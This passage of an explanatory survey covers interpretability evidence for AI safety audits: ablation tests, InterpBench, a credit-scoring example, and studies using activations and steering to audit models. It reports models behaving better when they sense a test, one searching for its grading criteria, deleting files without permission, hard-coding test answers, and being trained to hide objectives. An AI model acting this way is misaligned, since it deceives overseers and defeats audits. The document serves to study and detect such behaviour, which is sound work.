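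In Pythia-410M, ablating the selected sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66 to 92% of the effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2 to 7%. The selected sets had recovery scores between 0.76 and 0.97. When all the Cs came first, heads selected by sensitivity alone removed more of the effect (70% instead of 66%) but had a lower recovery score (0.65 instead of 0.76). An experimenter who used only ablation would have preferred these heads, even though they were worse at reproducing the effect.

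The two tests can also distinguish the maximum from the product. For a single input, the removal score is 0 for the maximum and 1 for the product. Average recovery is ½ for both, because each function passes in one direction and fails in the other. The two directions therefore also need separate scores.

The results still depended on the method, even though the tests agreed. In a further check with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs, the lowest removal score was between 0.52 and 0.81, depending on the symbol order. Adding a head also lowered the combined score in 17 to 31% of the comparisons, which shows that the heads interact. When Li and colleagues kept the selected heads but changed the answer words, only 6% of 1,024 combinations of prompts and answers met their thresholds for both scores.

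In the next experiment, the model read written reports and had to say which of two states more reports supported. Ablating eight of the heads selected on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. The heads selected on symbol prompts evidently matter for more than symbols, but they may help the model say "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

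### Models with known circuits

Even when interventions agree, we can't confirm that they found the right parts, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. Of these circuits, 85 came from short programs and one was a simplified circuit for the names task.

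A transformer trained to give the same answers as a program could reach them in another way. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues patched parts of the transformer during training, made the same change to the matching variables in the program, and penalised the transformer when the outputs differed. They also patched parts that were supposed to be outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, transformers could match the program perfectly while parts outside the circuit still influenced their answers.

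They tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did best overall, and a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the training had made the gradients very small. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, on circuits researchers had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. But on one of the 16 models, ACDC did worse than every method except ordinary attribution patching.

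Researchers can also use known circuits to compare ablation methods. Only parts inside the circuits affected the output under mean ablation, but parts outside them also did under zero ablation. This supports the view that zero ablation produces false positives, though Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean the circuits aren't entirely correct. Their training method keeps parts outside the circuits from passing on information that varies between inputs, but those parts can still add a constant that the rest of the model relies on, and zero ablation removes it.

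The models are tiny and each does only one task, so a method that works on them may still fail on a large language model. Because the training used patching, the benchmark may also favour methods that rely on similar interventions. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark mainly as a minimum test, since a method that can't find the circuit in such a simple model is unlikely to find one in a much larger one.

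## Which signals a safety audit can rely on

An auditor may want to claim that a model uses a certain input, that it doesn't, that an internal feature drives some behaviour, or that a proposed change will remove the behaviour. These claims need different evidence. The table shows what each signal can contribute.

| Claim | Weight size | Activation strength | Attribution score | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
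| The model uses this input | Shows only that a route exists | Shows at most that the information is present | A nonzero gradient shows that the output responds near the tested input | One changed output is proof, if nothing else in the input changed |
| The model doesn't use this input | Proof only if every path from the input contains a zero weight | No support | Weak, because saturation or cancellation can also give zero | Limits how often the input can matter in similar cases |
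| This feature drives the behaviour | Suggests candidates | Suggests candidates | Usually gives a better shortlist | Needed, with random features for comparison |
| This change will remove the behaviour | No support | No support | Rough estimate for small changes | Make the change and test it on new inputs |

"Does not use" is the hardest claim to support. A single example can prove that a model uses an input, but proving the opposite would take every combination of inputs, because a model can ignore an input in nearly all cases and depend on it in the rest. Suppose an auditor changes one input on $n$ randomly chosen cases and the output never changes. The share $p$ of all cases in which the same change would matter could still be as large as the solution of

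$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac3n$$

at 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a change, up to 0.1% of cases could still be affected, which is 1,000 people in a million. The limit also holds only for that particular change and for cases like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover a rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

In a small model with a separate slot for each input, zero weights can show that an input has no effect. This test doesn't work in a language model, because every token passes through the same weights. A null result for an internal feature is even weaker evidence, because a backup elsewhere in the network can hide the feature's role.

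### Does a credit model use postcode?

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by their income $I$ in thousands of pounds, their years in the current job $Y$, and the percentage $q$ of earlier borrowers in their postcode area who defaulted:

$$\text{score}=I+2Y-\text{ReLU}(5q-I)$$

The lender approves applicants who score 35 or more. The last term lowers the score of people whose income is low compared with the default rate in their area. A typical applicant from area A has $I=30$, $Y=5$ and $q=8$, and scores 30 + 10 − 10 = 30, so the lender rejects them. A typical applicant from area B has $I=45$, $Y=6$ and $q=4$, and scores 57.

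The raw weight on the postcode variable is 5, the largest in the model, but it would be 500 if the lender stored the postcode's default rate as 0.08 instead of 8. The weight shows only that postcode can affect the score.

Standardising the inputs, using standard deviations of 20 for income, 4 for years and 2 for the default rate, gives direct weights of 20 on income, 8 on years and 10 on postcode. Postcode drops from first to second, although rescaling the hidden unit could still change the postcode weight. Standardising also doesn't show whose scores postcode affects. The penalty is zero for anyone whose income is at least $5q$.

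An attribution score applies to one applicant. For the applicant from area A, the gradient with respect to $q$ is −5, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 from area B gives −20. Integrated gradients, with the typical applicant from area B as the baseline, gives −5.7 for postcode, −19.3 for income and −2 for years, which add up to the difference of −27 between the two applicants' scores. Both methods show that postcode lowers this applicant's score, but by different amounts, because the penalty is active on only part of the path between the two applicants.

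Changing only this applicant's postcode shows that it affected the decision. With $q=4$, the score rises from 30 to 40 and the model approves the loan. The effect of 10 matches neither attribution score. The reverse swap, moving the applicant from area B to $q=8$, changes nothing, because an income of 45 is above the cut-off of 40. An auditor who tested only people with high incomes could have concluded that the model doesn't use postcode.

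The last step is to swap the postcode together with the inputs correlated with it. Giving the applicant from area A the postcode, typical income and typical job history of area B raises the score by 27. This shows how differently the model treats typical applicants from the two areas. It doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant moved house, since moving wouldn't in itself raise their income.

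The joint swap also helps the auditor judge a proposed remedy. Deleting the postcode term would raise the first applicant's score to 40 and leave the second's at 57, so 17 points of the 27-point difference between areas would remain. The auditor would still need data on outcomes to tell whether the remaining difference matches real differences in repayment, and still wouldn't know how the model treats less typical applicants.

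In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of the language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named inputs. Each version followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those inputs. Gradient-based scores distinguished the inputs in the rule from the others fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.79. Scores from sparse autoencoder features did no better than guessing. Some other readouts depended mostly on which input they were scoring, such as colour or horsepower, and hardly at all on whether the rule used it.

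The gradient scores helped less with predicting decisions. For models trained without explanations, an investigating model that saw ten decisions predicted new ones with 75.0% accuracy, and the best gradient-based score raised this to 79.7%. Knowing which inputs a rule uses doesn't reveal its thresholds. When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to explain themselves truthfully, prompting for a reason worked best, at 81.8%. When the models were trained to give false reasons, the same prompt gave 73.1%, slightly worse than the examples alone. Gradient scores helped in both cases, so they're most useful when an auditor can't trust a model's explanations.

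### Activation differences as leads

An auditor can use activations to decide where to look, without computing gradients. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated the average difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these differences into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write. With a difference added, one model trained on the baking facts was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and wrote about cakes.

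An investigating agent that had results from the activation differences and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without those results identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. The agent with the results still identified it for 82% when it could ask no questions.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the differences affected the models' predictions by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models, far more than the same replacement along randomly sampled activation differences did. In two of the models it improved predictions on ordinary text, which suggests that the models had overfitted to the narrow fine-tuning data.

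The method needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and the traces seem specific to narrow training, since broad chat training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above the grade for naming the general topic. Activation differences are therefore a good source of leads about a narrowly trained model, but an auditor learns little from finding no traces in a model with more varied training.

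### Features found by activation and tested by steering

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes such a search in a commercial model, followed by interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use. The researchers compared an early version with the final one and ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much their average activation had risen on test prompts. On one set of prompts designed to tempt the model into misconduct, the top feature was one they had labelled "fake or suspicious content". Many others in the top ten related to formatting, such as colons in data files or fragments of words.

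The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested, including four of the features that had risen, and steered the model away from each. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 tempting prompts and mentioned a possible test on more than 80 of them. Steering away from any of the directions made it mention tests less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

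The results with random features make it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect, but they don't show what the chosen directions mean. Steering away from "fake or suspicious content" might make the model less wary in general. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled text.

To find out how much the features matter without steering, the researchers sampled 1,000 responses from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations only weakly predicted misaligned behaviour. Steering the features can change the model's behaviour, but they explain only a small part of how it varies without steering.

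Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes further experiments that use features and attribution graphs as practical tools. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that inhibiting awareness of evaluation modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and so would guard against misuse in real use too. Mowshowitz comments that testing this shouldn't be very difficult.

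The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how Anthropic used activations to monitor training. The researchers found features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts similar to the reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which Claude was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria.

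Researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, in earlier versions of the model. Features related to breaking rules were often active during these actions. But steering with them made the actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where a stronger signal of wrongdoing led to caution or refusal. High activation of such a feature is a good reason to read a transcript, but it doesn't show whether the feature makes the action more or less likely.

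The results for emotions were more consistent. Steering towards calm made the model reason less before acting and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or caution did the opposite. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts. The agreement between natural activations and steering is better evidence than either alone.

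### Units that respond to stereotypes

In a study of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2, the activation signal did much worse. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, compared activations on sentences that end in a stereotyped word, an anti-stereotyped word or an unrelated word. If a unit's activations on the three are $a_s$, $a_a$ and $a_r$, its score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a}+\frac{a_s}{a_r}\right)$$

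Some units in GPT-2 Small had very high scores, up to about 708,000. D'Souza took the 100 top-scoring units from each of the embeddings, the attention heads and the MLP outputs, set them to zero one at a time and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the stereotyped word. The average reduction was between 0.01% and 0.03%, depending on the type of unit. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotyped word more likely.

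The study gives three different figures for the largest reduction: 0.71% in the results table, 2.38% in the text, and at most 0.03% in the conclusion. The 0.03% is the highest average in the table. The effects are very small by any of these figures.

The scoring formula may be part of the problem. A unit with an activation of 0.5 on the stereotyped word and 0.00001 on the other two gets a score of 50,000, while one with activations of 5 and 1 gets only 5. The ranking therefore favours units that are close to zero on the comparison words, even if they are only weakly active on the stereotyped one. Ranking units by a better activation score might have identified more influential ones.

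D'Souza also trained a probe to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences and used Shapley values to find which attention-head units the probe relied on most. Removing about 5% of the units lowered the probe's accuracy to chance. But removing high-ranking units from Llama 3.2 1B itself only lowered the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence from 58.2% to 57.7% (50% would be neutral).

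D'Souza attributes this to many units carrying the stereotype, so that those that remain can make up for the missing ones. The probe may also have relied on information that has little influence on the model's output, as in the film-review study. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations, but in both, ranking units by activation or by their value to a probe didn't identify a change that would remove the behaviour.

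### Do internal signals help investigators?

Researchers can test an auditing tool by hiding a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool helps someone find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* used an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess.

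With ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools generated many varied prompts automatically, without using the model's internals. The best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models given the stronger kind. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false leads.

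A list of top features can point an auditing agent towards a problem, but the agent may still miss it. One model was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. With automatically generated prompts, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't form the right hypothesis from it, asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

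The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more from the same tools. The target models are also a concern, because Minder and colleagues' results suggest that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to inspect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that tools that help with implanted behaviours may help less with natural ones.

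*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that auditors without internal access were more successful when the model's written reasoning mentioned its planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The pattern was similar for auditors with internal tools. Those tools would be most valuable when the reasoning leaves the bias out, but auditors who had them still did worse in those cases.

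### When to require an intervention

Signals that take little compute are useful mainly for their coverage. A monitor can record activations during every training run or conversation, and ranking features by how much they changed can suggest possibilities that nobody had thought to test.

Such signals can also give early warning. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. Its output suggested that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Claude almost never mentioned this awareness itself. The readings give developers a reason to check whether awareness changed the answers before relying on the test results, though they don't show that it did.

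Interventions are most worth doing when a claim will affect a decision, such as whether to release a model or which part to edit. The stereotype study would have supported a confident but wrong recommendation if D'Souza had examined only the activations. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which is another reason to check them against the model's behaviour.

Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a language model write reports on 60 policy passages. Some reports used internal evidence about how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage, while others used only evidence from the text. The reports with internal evidence cited more items (10.1 on average, compared with 3.9), but reviewers found their claims less well grounded in the passage. When Yoo supplied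 internal evidence from the wrong passage, the reports still cited 9.7 items on average. Of these 60 reports, 39 were mostly correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

The writer was a small model (7 billion parameters) that was interpreting policies, not auditing a model's behaviour, so the error rates may not carry over to professional audits. Deliberately giving the writer internal evidence from another case is still a useful check for any audit, because if its report cites that evidence just as readily, the report can't have depended on what the evidence showed.

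Yoo also ran activation patching on Gemma, separately from the reports. For questions about how binding a rule was, patching the last token restored about 20% of the correct answer's lead in layer 7 and 14% in layer 8, but the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For questions about who had authority, no part of the model passed the test. The reports had mostly cited feature labels and intermediate word predictions, which the patching didn't test.
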